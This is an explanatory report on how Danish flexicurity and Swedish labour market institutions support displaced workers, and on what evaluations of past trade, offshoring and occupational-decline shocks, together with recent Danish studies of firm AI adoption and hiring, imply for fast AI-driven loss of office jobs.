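# What evaluations of Danish and Swedish labour market programmes imply for fast job loss caused by AI

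## How Denmark and Sweden support workers who lose their jobs, and how the support is evaluated

Denmark and Sweden both allow employers to cut jobs when business requires it, and both publicly fund unemployment benefits, help with finding work and retraining for the people who lose them. The Danish system, called flexicurity, combines easy hiring and firing, generous income support and active help back into work. Sweden has similar aims but protects existing jobs more strongly, and its unions and employers run much of the early help. Economists have evaluated both systems closely, in Denmark partly through large experiments that the government organised.

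Whether the Danish and Swedish systems could cope with rapid job loss caused by AI depends on how they treat displaced workers, meaning employees who lose an established job because their employer or occupation shrinks. The OECD's *Back to Work Sweden* uses a slightly narrower definition, involuntary job loss due to firm closure or downsizing, and adds that displaced workers tend to earn less in their next job. The jobs at issue here involve routine cognitive work, which is office work that follows explicit procedures, such as bookkeeping, claims handling and data entry. Office jobs with fairly low educational requirements were already declining in Sweden when the Swedish policy research institute SNS published *Structural transformation of the Swedish labor market* (2023). The report predicted that AI would also affect white-collar jobs requiring more education, which earlier automation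 had spared.

### The Danish system, from dismissal to activation

In *Flexicurity*, the Danish labour market agency STAR describes a "golden triangle" of weak employment protection, income security and active labour market policy. The weak protection dates back to the September Agreement of 1899, in which employers accepted workers' right to organise and unions accepted employers' right to manage, including the right to hire and fire. According to the economists Kreiner and Svarer (2022) in *Danish Flexicurity*, unions still accept that right because the state compensates people who lose their jobs and helps them back into work.

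Kreiner and Svarer compare Denmark with the United States. On the OECD's index of employment protection, which runs from 0 to 6, Denmark scores 1.8 and the United States 1.3. The countries differ more in benefits. After three months without work, a single, childless Dane who earned two-thirds of the average wage has a replacement rate (benefits as a share of previous earnings, here after tax) of 83 percent, compared with 57 percent in the United States. In the third year, when Danish unemployment insurance has run out and only means-tested assistance remains, the Danish rate is still up to 67 percent, compared with 8 percent in the United States.

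Active labour market programmes make up the active part of the triangle. They are public help or requirements meant to get unemployed people into work, such as meetings, courses, work placements and wage subsidies. Denmark has spent more on them, relative to GDP, than any other OECD country. When people must take part to keep their benefits, this is called activation.

In an invented example, an insurer closes half its claims department in Copenhagen and dismisses a claims handler who has worked there for five years. Business in Denmark's *Resignation and termination*, a government guide for employers, lists shortage of work, restructuring and cost savings among the substantial reasons for a dismissal, so the insurer has a substantial reason to dismiss her. Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025) explains that office workers fall under the Act on Salaried Employees. The Act gives her four months'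 notice, on a scale that runs from one month for new employees to six months after nine years. If the insurer has at least 300 staff and dismisses 30 of them within 30 days, it must also negotiate with their representatives and notify the Regional Labour Market Council, and the dismissals cannot take effect for another 30 days.

After that, her income depends partly on whether she chose to join an unemployment insurance fund (in Danish, an *a-kasse*). To claim unemployment benefits, she must have been a member for at least a year, according to A-kasser.dk's *Unemployment benefits*, and must have earned enough over the previous three years, which takes at least a year of work. The fund then pays up to 90 percent of her previous salary, with a ceiling of DKK 22,041 a month in 2026. Long-standing members can get up to DKK 26,198 a month for the first three months. The benefits last two years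 within a three-year period.

In return, she has duties from the first day. Lederne's *Unemployment Benefits Guide 2026* (2026) lists them for members of one fund. She must register on a public job portal, complete a CV there within two weeks, log at least six applications a month and be able to start a job at one day's notice. Within two weeks of registering, the fund invites her to an in-person meeting, where an adviser draws up a plan for her job search. A second meeting follows within three months. Her municipality then takes over, and she attends two more meetings there over the next three months.

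She must start a programme within six months, according to STAR's *IT-Nyhedsbrev til jobcentre & a-kasser* (2026). It might be a course, a placement in a company or a job with a wage subsidy, and she has to keep applying for work during it. If she misses the first day, or quits without a valid reason, she loses three weeks of benefits.

This timetable dates from 1 July 2026 and is lighter than the one before it. The Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen* (2025), the agreement between the government and four other parties behind the reform, cut the legal minimum to four meetings and one programme in the first six months. Caseworkers may now exempt up to a quarter of the people closest to the labour market, if they judge that those people can find work on their own. Guidance and short upskilling courses again count as the compulsory programme, according to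 the Copenhagen municipality's memo *BIU-mandagsmail* (2026). Estimates of what Danish activation achieved shortly before the reform therefore reflect more intensive support than the claims handler would get today.

### How Sweden differs

A Swedish insurer could make the same cut, but it would have less say over whom to dismiss. Swedish law requires objective grounds for a dismissal, and lack of work is one of them. But according to *Section 7 of The Swedish Employment Protection Act*, the grounds fail if the employer could reasonably have offered the person other work. The employer must then follow an order of priority. Verksamt, the official guidance site for Swedish businesses, sums up the main rule as last in, first out, with age deciding between people who have served equally long. Employers may exempt three people from the list, and most central collective agreements let them negotiate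 a different order with the local union. The law therefore lets an insurer shrink its claims department, but shifts the job losses towards recent recruits unless the union agrees otherwise.

The help also comes from different organisations. Most of the Swedish labour market is covered by transition councils, which unions and employers run to help employees who are losing or changing jobs. They date from 1974. Gustafsson (2022), in *Factsheet for measure SE-1974-43/2484*, describes them as non-profit foundations that also advise the employer and the union during a redundancy. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise counts about fifteen. One of them, TRR, serves white-collar workers in the private sector and would help the claims handler. Her adviser there might assess her skills, coach her for interviews and contact employers.

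Timing is probably the most useful difference. The OECD describes the councils as doing much of their work between notice and dismissal. The public employment service, a national agency, supports people after the job has ended. The Danish timetable above begins only when the claims handler registers as unemployed, after her four months' notice has ended.

### The failure of the older Danish model

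For years, Danish employers could fire workers easily and unemployment benefits were generous, but unemployment was not low. In the 1980s a claimant could draw unemployment insurance for two and a half years, then qualify for another two and a half by taking part in a programme, so in practice benefits had almost no time limit. Programmes were few and voluntary, and people typically joined one only when their benefits were about to expire.

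Danish unemployment reached 10 percent in the early 1980s. The mid-decade boom lowered it only to 8 percent, and even at that level hourly pay in industry rose quickly, by 7 percent a year in 1986–87, or about 4 percent after inflation. Kreiner and Svarer read this as a sign that the system could not combine high income security with low unemployment. By 1993 the unemployment rate had climbed to 14 percent. A survey from the early 1990s, by the economists Pedersen and Smith, suggests one reason. About 40 percent of the people on unemployment insurance did not meet the standard international definition of unemployment, because they were not both looking for work and ready to take it.

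The 1994 reform changed the terms of support but not the rules on hiring and firing. Under a principle of "rights and duties", claimants kept their right to income and assistance but could lose their benefits if they didn't apply for jobs, take part in programmes and accept suitable offers. The share of unemployed people who took part in a programme during a year rose from one in six just before the reform to more than half in the decade before 2022. Later governments also shortened the benefit period, to four years around the turn of the century and then to two.

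Unemployment fell for most of the next 15 years. It averaged more than 10 percent from 1980 to 1994 and 4.4 percent from 2006 to 2020. Kreiner and Svarer attribute the fall mainly to the compulsory programmes, alongside the changes to unemployment insurance, and also consider several other explanations.

Danish unions conceded decisions about staffing to employers in 1899. In theory, collective bargaining can cover jobs as well as wages, and so keep people employed whose output does not cover their pay. But evidence on young workers suggests that Danish firms use their freedom to decide staffing. When Danes turn 18, the much higher adult minimum wage applies to them and their average hourly pay jumps by 40 percent. In the same month, a third of those with jobs lose them, and the age group's employment rate drops by 15 percentage points.

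Changes in wage setting are a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in unemployment. During the 1990s a growing share of Danish pay bargaining moved from the sector to the individual firm, which may have brought low wages closer to productivity and made more people employable. Kreiner and Svarer think this probably helped but was too small a change to explain the whole fall. They reject the Danish tax credit for people in work as an explanation because it began only in 2004, after most of the fall had happened.

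Using long averages avoids the mistake of measuring from the worst year, but the evidence is still a before-and-after comparison of a single country that changed its programmes, its benefits and its wage bargaining within about a decade. The unemployment curve can't be used to separate the effects of the three, and the 4.4 percent reflects the whole package, including the shorter benefits. Kreiner helped to develop the theory of compulsory programmes that he and Svarer rely on, and Svarer co-wrote several of the evaluations, so they know the field well but may be less impartial about it. Compulsion seems to have made a real contribution to the fall in unemployment, but nobody appears to have measured how large a share it explains.

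### Why compulsion might work at all

A government would like to pay high benefits to people who cannot find work, but it cannot tell them apart from people who would rather not work at the wages on offer. According to the theory, compulsory activity helps separate the two groups, so it can be worth having even if the activity itself is useless, such as digging holes and filling them in again.

An example with invented numbers illustrates Kreiner and Svarer's argument. Suppose unemployment insurance pays DKK 20,000 a month and basic social assistance pays DKK 12,000, but only the insurance requires 100 hours of activity a month. An eager job seeker who values free time at only DKK 40 an hour gives up DKK 4,000 worth of it to gain DKK 8,000, and so is better off on the insurance. Someone who values free time at DKK 100 an hour would give up DKK 10,000 worth for the same gain, and so is better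 off on social assistance. The requirement also deters people who have jobs but would leave them for a benefit without conditions. The state can then afford to be generous to the people the insurance was designed for.

Compulsory participation may also lead people who are genuinely unemployed to search harder for work or accept a lower wage to avoid the programme. Unions may moderate their wage demands too, because losing a job becomes less comfortable for their members.

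However, screening reduces claims only if some claimants do not want to work, as was evidently true of many in the early 1990s. If several insurers dismissed thousands of claims handlers within a year, most of the new claimants would presumably want to work, so a requirement meant to screen out the unwilling would remove few people. Programmes would then be worth their cost only if they helped people into jobs or got them to accept jobs they would otherwise have turned down.

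### Measuring whether a programme works

Comparing people who took part in a programme with people who did not is misleading because of selection bias, the error that arises when participants would have fared differently from non-participants anyway. In an ordinary year such as 2007, about half of all Danish unemployment spells ended within three months, according to Torben Andersen's 2021 overview for IZA World of Labor. A programme that starts after six months excludes these short spells, so it will look harmful if its participants are compared with everyone else, even if it helps them. The old voluntary programmes also suffered from selection bias, since many people joined them to renew their benefits. The 2026 reform adds a new source of bias because it is designed so that caseworkers exempt the people most likely to find work unaided.

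Randomised trials remove the bias by letting chance decide who gets the programme. Kreiner and Svarer count eleven that the Danish employment ministry had organised since 2005. The first, Quickly Back to Work, covered everyone in two counties who became unemployed during the winter of 2005–06 and was entitled to unemployment insurance benefits. People born on the 1st to the 15th of a month got early job search courses, frequent meetings and, if still unemployed after 18 weeks, at least three months in a full-time programme. People born later in the month got the usual treatment. The day of the month on which people are born doesn't affect how employable they are, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment.

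Where nobody has run a trial, economists look for a natural experiment, a situation in which a rule or an accident causes similar people to be treated differently. In the study of 18-year-olds, for example, workers one month short of 18 differ very little from those who have just turned 18, except in their minimum wage. Results from this method are established only for people near the dividing line, so a finding about teenagers in their first jobs may not apply to a 50-year-old bookkeeper.

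A compulsory programme can affect employment before it starts, while it runs and after it ends, and evaluators have a name for each effect. A hypothetical trial randomly splits 200 newly unemployed people into two groups of 100. People in one group learn that they must attend an eight-week course if they are still unemployed after week 10. In this example, everyone who finds a job keeps it.

| People who find work | No course | Compulsory course | Difference |
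|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–10, before the course | 40 | 46 | +6: threat effect |
| Weeks 11–18, during the course | 15 | 8 | −7: lock-in effect |
| Weeks 19–44, after the course | 20 | 26 | +6: post-programme effect |
| Total | 75 | 80 | +5 |

The threat effect occurs when people leave unemployment because a compulsory programme is approaching. The lock-in effect is the drop in the number who find work while they attend, because they have less time to search or want to finish the programme. The post-programme effect is the change in employment after the programme ends, for instance because participants learned something useful. An evaluator who stopped counting in week 18 would find 55 people in work without the course and 54 with it, and might conclude that the course was not worthwhile. One who studied only the 54 people who attended would miss the threat effect. Only the totals give a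 clean comparison, because by week 11 different people have left each group and those who remain are no longer quite alike.

The trial outcomes in Kreiner and Svarer's review are time spent in unemployment, weeks in work and the effect on public finances. They do not include pay in the new job, although lower pay is a large part of what displaced workers lose.

The Danish reform agreement provides for two more trials, each lasting three years with an evaluation of its effects on employment. According to KL, the association of Danish municipalities, 25,000 benefit recipients in one trial may choose who runs their meetings for the first four months, and in the other the insurance funds keep responsibility for 100,000 recipients for four months instead of three. How much anyone can learn from the trials will depend on how the authorities select the participants.

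A national policy can have a different effect from the one measured in a trial, even a perfectly randomised one. Quickly Back to Work took place during the boom before the 2008 financial crisis, when there were plenty of vacancies for job seekers who searched harder. The two groups also lived in the same counties and applied for many of the same jobs, so some treated job seekers may have taken jobs that people in the control group would otherwise have got, which economists call crowding out. In that case the trial overstates how many extra people the programme brought into work, and the error could grow if a whole occupation started looking for new jobs at once.

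## What earlier fast shocks did to Danish and Swedish workers

Quickly Back to Work covered newly unemployed people, regardless of why they were out of work. Other economists have studied workers displaced by mass layoffs, cheap imports, offshoring or the decline of their occupations over decades. They used administrative registers that follow people from job to job for years.

### Mass layoffs in seven countries

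Estimates of how much workers' earnings fall after they lose a job vary widely, even within one country. French estimates range from 16 to 36 percent because researchers define layoffs differently and use different comparison groups. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, therefore used the same research design on register data from seven countries.

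The displaced workers in the study were aged 50 or under, had spent at least three years at a workplace with at least 50 employees, and left in a year when it closed or shrank by at least 30 percent. Each was matched with someone of the same sex in the same industry, with similar age, earnings, tenure and employer size, who did not lose a job in this way. The comparison runs from five years before the layoff to five years after it. The Danish sample has about 202,000 displaced workers, who lost their jobs between 1983 and 2017, and the Swedish sample has about 109,000, who lost theirs between 1994 and 2016.

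| Country | Earnings loss, year 1 | Earnings loss, year 5 | Fall in employment, year 5 | Fall in daily pay for those in work, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 points | 4% |
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 points | 8% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 points | 7% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 points | 12% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 points | 5% |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 points | 7% |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 points | 17% |

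Most of the gap between northern and southern Europe comes from people who did not get back to work. About 20 percent of Danes and Swedes who lost their jobs in 2010 had not found work by the following year. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, between 15 and 25 percent still had not found work after five years.

The employment column counts anyone who had any paid work during the year as employed, so it understates time out of work. In Denmark, displaced workers were 4 percentage points less likely to have any paid work in the fifth year, and those who worked earned about 4 percent less per day. By rough arithmetic, these two effects explain about two-thirds of the 12 percent loss. The rest presumably comes from people who worked for only part of the year. Lower pay seems to matter more in Sweden, but the Swedish registers do not record exact days worked, so the Swedish pay figure may partly reflect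 unemployment.

Bertheau and colleagues also estimated how much each employer pays compared with others, after adjusting for differences in their workers. Moves to lower-paying employers explain 44 percent of the fall in daily pay after five years in Denmark and 51 percent in Sweden. A bookkeeper who moves from a bank to a lower-paying retailer can therefore take a pay cut without having lost any skill, and retraining would do little about that part of the loss.

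The size of the estimated losses depends on who displaced workers are compared with. The matched workers could change jobs or become unemployed for other reasons. When Bertheau and colleagues instead compared displaced workers with people who kept the same employer for the next five years, the estimated Danish loss more than doubled. They also found that displaced men lost a larger share of their earnings than displaced women in Denmark and Sweden, while women lost a larger share in Spain, Italy and France.

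### Why small losses do not show that the programmes worked

French workers lost about as much as Danish and Swedish workers, and France is not usually considered a flexicurity country, so these results may not be due to Danish and Swedish labour market programmes. Workers' characteristics explain little of the variation between countries, so differences between the countries themselves probably matter. These could be differences in programmes, wage setting, job turnover or the mix of employers.

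Some evidence suggests that the programmes reduce the losses workers suffer after losing a job. VATT's *Long-term effects of losing a job are less severe in Northern Europe*, a summary from a Finnish research institute, reports a strong association between spending on active labour market programmes and smaller losses. But it describes the result as correlational. Governments that spend heavily on programmes tend to do other things differently too.

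If activation were the main reason for the small Danish losses, they should have shrunk after 1994, when a reform made programmes compulsory. The Danish sample starts in 1983, early enough to show such a change, but Bertheau and colleagues found a marked trend only in Italy, where losses grew. However, *Flexicurity and the Economic Crisis 2008‑2009*, an OECD working paper, reports that the income losses of displaced Danes had declined over time, mainly because they found new work faster. Governments also shortened the benefit period in those years, so activation may not be the reason for the decline.

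The seven-country comparison is therefore good evidence that displaced Danes and Swedes do comparatively well, but weak evidence about why. It also mostly covers layoffs at one workplace at a time. In an average year, such layoffs affected about 3 percent of the Danish workers the researchers considered and about 1 percent of the Swedish ones. Most of those laid off could presumably apply for much the same job with other employers.

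### Danish textile workers and Chinese competition

Danish textile workers faced a shock to their whole industry. The European Union had long limited imports of Chinese textiles and clothing, but it removed quotas in January 2002 and January 2005, after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. China's share of Danish textile and clothing imports rose from just over 10 percent in 1998 to 32 percent in 2010. Employment in the Danish industry halved between 1999 and 2007.

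*Workers Beneath the Floodgates* (Utar 2016) followed 10,511 people who worked in the industry in 1999. Of these, 4,917 worked for firms that made goods the quotas protected, and 5,594 worked for other textile and clothing firms. The two groups had similar ages, education and pay, and both lived through the industry's general decline, so comparing them convincingly isolates the effect of the new competition. The comparison leaves out any harm the general decline did to both groups.

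Over the nine years from 2002 to 2010, workers whose employers got 28 percent of their revenue from quota goods lost earnings equal to 89 percent of one year's pay, compared with workers whose employers got none. The exposed workers lost about 1.3 years' pay at their original firms and made up about half of that in service jobs. The loss came from working fewer hours, and hourly pay did not fall.

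Income support replaced most of the lost earnings, so annual personal income, which includes benefits and pensions, fell by only about 1 percent on average. The Danish system therefore worked as insurance, even though many of the workers did not regain stable employment.

Losses varied widely by education and occupation. College-educated workers recovered fully, while those with at most a high-school education lost 143 percent of a year's pay. The differences between occupations are more informative because the initial losses were similar. Utar explains in a later summary of the research that managers, clerks and machine operators each lost about one and a half years' pay from their original employers. Over nine years, clerks and service workers recovered their whole loss, while machine operators were still down by about a year's pay.

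Utar attributes the difference to how well people's skills fitted the growing service sector. A textile firm's clerk could do similar work for a service company, but a machine operator usually could not. Formal education alone does not explain the pattern, because workers with vocational training for manufacturing had more additional unemployment than the least educated workers, while those with vocational training for services had none.

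Machine operators found new jobs fairly quickly, usually full-time ones in services, but they later lost those jobs and became unemployed again, often repeatedly.

### Workers whose tasks moved abroad

Offshoring resembles automation more closely than import competition does, because the employer survives and moves only some of its tasks abroad. *The Wage Effects of Offshoring* (Hummels, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2011) linked Danish workers to their private-sector employers' imports and exports. It found that workers displaced from offshoring firms lost more earnings than other displaced workers, and that low-skilled workers had larger and longer-lasting losses than high-skilled workers.

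Offshoring also affected people who kept their jobs. In the version published in 2014, Hummels and colleagues found that among workers who stayed with the same employer, it raised the pay of the high-skilled and lowered the pay of the low-skilled. Estimates based only on layoffs therefore leave out the pay that low-skilled workers lost while keeping their jobs.

*Offshoring, transition, and training* found that Danish workers displaced from offshoring firms had more difficulty returning to work than other displaced workers, although they took more vocational training.

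One plausible reason is that when a task becomes cheaper to do abroad, several employers stop hiring people to do it at home. A worker who loses a job because one firm was badly run does not face that problem. Offshoring firms may also have paid unusually well, so their former employees would have had more to lose. The results fit both explanations, and both probably contributed.

### Swedes in occupations that slowly declined

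Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, studied a slower change. They added up what each of 877,324 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and in work in 1985 earned from 1986 to 2013. Some had started in occupations that later shrank, such as typist, telephone operator and machine fitter.

"Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline" classes a Swedish occupation as declining if employment in the equivalent American occupation had fallen by more than a quarter since the mid-1980s. The American data had finer categories, which separated typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. Using American data also reduced the risk of confusing cause and effect, because Swedish workers' career changes could have affected Swedish employment figures. About 13 percent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later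 declined by this measure.

Workers who started in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less over the 28 years, and spent about six fewer months in work, than people of the same age, sex, education, pay and county. When the researchers compared only people in similar occupations and industries, the gaps narrowed to about 2 percent and two months. Workers lost about as much from declines linked to a specific technology as from other declines.

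The narrower comparison may understate the typists' losses, because former typists who take other office jobs may hold down pay for the people already there. Edin and colleagues checked for this by dropping groups of related occupations in which some were declining and others were not. The estimated loss rose only slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent. At this pace of change, neighbouring occupations seem to have absorbed the newcomers without much harm.

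Workers in the lowest-paid third of a declining occupation did worse than average, losing 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of employment. Edin and colleagues suggest that workers who earned little in their old occupation also found it harder to get established in a new one. Many better-paid workers, by contrast, could leave before they had to. Workers who started in declining occupations were roughly half as likely as other workers to still be in the same occupation in 2013.

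The slow pace of decline helps explain the small average loss. Over 28 years, employment in the declining Swedish occupations fell behind employment in other occupations by roughly 20 to 30 percent, or about 1 percent a year. Employers can manage much of such a decline by hiring fewer young people and waiting for older staff to retire. Among workers who were 37 to 48 in 1985, slightly earlier retirement explains about half of the lost employment.

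Swedish programmes may also have helped, but Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, using noisier data. They also caution against applying their results to machine learning. Workers could lose more if the decline were faster, or if it affected professionals who have spent years learning a particular skill.

### Denmark in the crisis of 2008–09

The financial crisis reduced employment across the Danish economy at once. Denmark had one of the larger falls in GDP, after a boom in which unemployment had dropped below a sustainable level. Employers cut hiring sharply, unemployment rose, and employment recovered only gradually.

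Even so, most unemployment spells were still fairly short in 2009, although people left unemployment more slowly than before the crisis. In 2007, 30 percent of spells lasted less than four weeks, according to Andersen's overview for IZA World of Labor. Hiring soon picked up, and the rates at which people entered and left jobs returned to their earlier levels or higher.

Denmark entered the crisis with little long-term unemployment. In 2008 the long-term unemployed made up 13.5 percent of all unemployed Danes, compared with 52.5 percent in Germany, according to OECD figures that Utar cites. During the crisis years, both long-term and youth unemployment remained at about half the EU average. *Flexicurity and the Economic Crisis 2008‑2009* found no strong sign, at that early stage, that unemployment would become as persistent as after previous recessions.

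Andersen regards high turnover as a form of work sharing. When people constantly leave and enter jobs, many workers are briefly unemployed, and fewer are unemployed for years. But turnover shares out the available jobs without adding to them, and it helps a worker only if some vacancies suit her. The crisis cut demand for bookkeepers, as it did for almost everyone else, but it did not make bookkeeping obsolete, so many people could go back to the work they knew.

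Short unemployment spells are also weaker evidence of recovery than they appear. The machine operators in Utar's study moved quickly into new jobs but still lost a year's pay, because the jobs did not last. Someone who is unemployed for two months in each of four years is out of work for eight months in total, but the national figures count this as four short spells.

### Which kinds of shock cause lasting losses

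The table below classifies the shocks by speed, breadth and whether employers were still hiring in occupations that use similar skills. The hiring column is partly a judgement, since only Utar closely examined how workers' skills fitted the available jobs.

| Shock | Speed | Breadth | Hiring in neighbouring occupations | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass layoffs | Sudden | Single workplaces | Usually continued | 11–12% of earnings in year 5 |
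| End of textile quotas | A few years | One industry | Strong for clerks, weak for machine operators | None for clerks; about a year's pay over nine years for operators |
| Offshoring | Differed between firms | Particular tasks | Probably weaker for the tasks that moved | Larger than after other layoffs, especially for low-skilled workers |
| Declining Swedish occupations | Decades | Many separate occupations | Usually continued | 2–5% of 28 years' earnings; 8–11% for the lowest-paid third |
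| 2008–09 crisis | Sudden | Whole economy | Fell, then recovered | Little increase in long-term unemployment |

The Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020 came even faster, but the Danish state paid employers to keep their staff. About 90 percent of the people on that scheme in April were in work in October, so most of them never lost their jobs.

Whether neighbouring occupations are hiring appears to be the best predictor of whether losses last. Utar's comparison gives the clearest support because clerks and machine operators faced the same shock at the same time and lost similar amounts from their original employers, so the shock's speed and breadth can't explain why only the clerks recovered. Clerks and operators differ in other ways, but the same pattern appears between people with vocational education for services and those who trained for manufacturing.

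Swedish workers in declining occupations lost more when the whole economy was weak, during the deep recession of the early 1990s and again after 2008. Their occupations had been shrinking for years, but in a recession there were fewer other jobs to move to. In Denmark the 2008–09 crisis was sudden and broad, yet long-term unemployment stayed low once employers began hiring again.

This ranking is tentative because the studies cover different countries and periods, and a 12 percent loss in the fifth year after a layoff is not directly comparable with a 5 percent loss over 28 years. Speed also affects hiring in neighbouring occupations, because many people who lose their jobs at the same time compete for the same vacancies. The Danish textile and clothing industry had only about 13,000 workers in 1999, so its clerks added little to the number of people looking for office work.

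None of these episodes combined a rapid and permanent fall in demand for one occupation with similar falls in neighbouring occupations. That combination would be dangerous for the Copenhagen claims handler. If her insurer cuts its claims department while other employers are still hiring for customer service, payroll and administration, her prospects resemble those of the textile clerks, who recovered. If those employers are automating the same tasks, her prospects are closer to those of the machine operators. A fall in vacancies in those neighbouring occupations would probably give an earlier warning of lasting losses than the national unemployment rate, which can stay low while one group of workers moves between short-lived jobs.

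## How AI is changing office employment in Denmark and Sweden

Danish and Swedish employers seem to have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer people for office jobs. There is little evidence yet that they are dismissing many workers because of it. But most of the employment data end in 2024 or 2025, and AI can do far more now than it could then.

### Which jobs are exposed

Economists usually start with AI exposure, the overlap between what AI can do and what an occupation requires. Exposure does not measure adoption or job loss. A highly exposed worker might lose her job to AI, or keep it and use AI to work faster.

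In the IMF paper *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Denmark's Labor Market*, Renault (2025) tries to separate exposed jobs in which AI is likely to assist workers from those in which it is likely to replace them. Renault adds a score for complementarity, which is higher when a job's social, ethical and physical setting makes AI more likely to assist. Teachers and health professionals have high exposure and high complementarity. Many administrators, sales staff and IT specialists have high exposure but low complementarity, and Renault classes them as at risk of displacement. By this measure, about 21 percent of Danish workers are at risk, including 25 percent of private-sector workers and 13 percent of public-sector workers.

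Tang (2026) applied the same method to Sweden in *Labor Market Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. About 70 percent of Swedish workers are in occupations highly exposed to AI, and AI complements roughly 70 percent of those jobs. That also leaves about a fifth of the workforce (30 percent of 70 percent) at risk.

"High exposure" here means more exposed than the median occupation. About half of all occupations will always count as highly exposed, so the share of workers counted as at risk would barely change if AI got better at everything. The estimate of one in five is useful for identifying which workers are vulnerable, but not for predicting how many will lose their jobs.

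Exposure to AI now extends well beyond routine cognitive work. Older software could only do work that someone had broken down into explicit rules, but generative AI can draft a letter or write a program without them. In an insurance office, for example, AI now overlaps with a claims handler's routine work of checking policy numbers against a database, but also with judging whether an account of a burglary is plausible and explaining a refusal to an upset customer.

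The Dynamic AI Occupational Exposure index links AI's results on benchmark tests to Swedish occupations. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) lists writers, statisticians, actuaries, economists and software developers among the index's most exposed occupations. Roofers, miners and professional athletes are among the least exposed.

### How quickly AI is improving

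Exposure scores give little idea of how often AI can finish a whole piece of work, which the Remote Labor Index measures more directly. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the index counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

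A freelance project has a written brief and a finished product, so it is easier to hand over to AI than most office jobs, where people also chase missing information, deal with colleagues and take responsibility for mistakes. A score of 41 percent therefore doesn't mean that AI could replace 41 percent of office workers. The most recent Danish employment estimates run to late 2025, when even the best agents failed at nearly every project in the index, so any effect on jobs up to then came from much weaker AI than employers can buy today.

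### Danish firms that adopted AI hired fewer people

The most detailed Danish evidence comes from *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler of Danmarks Nationalbank, the central bank. They combined Statistics Denmark's survey of firms' IT use with a monthly register of every wage payment in the country. Statistics Denmark kept asking firms about AI when the EU's statistics office dropped its questions in 2022, so the economists could identify firms that first used AI in 2023 and follow them for almost three years. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, mostly because firms began using AI to generate text and code. By September 2026 it was 59 percent, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026).

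Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and to employ more educated people than other firms, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would suffer from selection bias. Bonin and colleagues instead estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021–22, projected it forward, and measured how far the firm later departed from it. They then checked whether adopters had fallen further behind their trends than non-adopters in the same industry.

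A hypothetical accounting firm has 50 employees at the start of 2023 and has been adding two a year. On that trend, it would have 56 by the end of 2025. If it still has 50, it is about 11 percent below trend, although it has not dismissed anyone. If similar firms without AI have kept to their trends, the gap between adopters and non-adopters is the full 11 percent.

That was also the average gap in the real data by late 2025, up from 6 percent after two years. It varied a great deal:

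| Employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023 | Gap to trend, compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|
| All adopters | 11% below |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent staff | About 15% below |
| Larger adopters | On trend |
| AI-exposed occupations | About 25% below |
| Other occupations | 7% below |

The gap arose because firms hired fewer people, while the number leaving did not increase. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24 percent below trend, and the average age of the workforce rose. Young university graduates were affected most. Larger firms also moved jobs from exposed to less exposed occupations, but their total employment did not fall behind.

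Hourly pay at firms that adopted AI did not change relative to pay at firms that did not, but this comparison could miss a general fall in pay. If AI reduced the going rate for bookkeepers, both groups of firms would pay them less, and the comparison would show no effect. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler 2026), a set of slides on an earlier version of the study, acknowledges this problem.

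Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall in employment. A firm's owners may decide to stop expanding and buy AI as part of the same plan, in which case employment would have levelled off anyway. The trend is also a weak point because it extends two years of recovery from the pandemic for another three. If adopters grew unusually fast during the recovery, they would later have fallen behind their trends even without AI, and the gap would have widened steadily, as it did.

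Neither explanation easily accounts for a gap more than three times as large in exposed occupations as in others, so AI probably reduced hiring. The size of the reduction is less certain. The estimate in the June slides was about 8 percent over two years, or about 14 percent when the economists reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters more closely.

Bonin and colleagues found no clear effect of AI adoption on total employment in Denmark, because the adopters that fell behind employ too few people to affect it. AI-exposed industries did lose jobs, but they attribute only about a quarter of that loss to AI adoption. The rest occurred because those industries had more firms that were shrinking, whether or not they used AI.

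According to B.T.'s *Analyse* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, infers that the people whom AI adopters no longer hire are finding jobs elsewhere. She does not rule out a later fall in employment, or a rise if AI leads to new firms and new kinds of work. Her inference fits the totals, but the study could not follow these people because registers do not show who would otherwise have been hired. They may have found work that pays less or makes little use of their education.

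### Why an earlier Danish study found almost no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) reached a different conclusion with data up to December 2024. They surveyed people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and customer support specialists, and linked the answers to registers of pay and hours. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not, before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

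Two years after the launch, the study's estimates ruled out average effects of more than 2 percent on users' earnings and hours, and on total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed occupations, but no faster at those workplaces. The estimates implied that adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a fall of about 0.6 points in the early-career share of employment. Employers seemed to be reorganising work instead. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their jobs.

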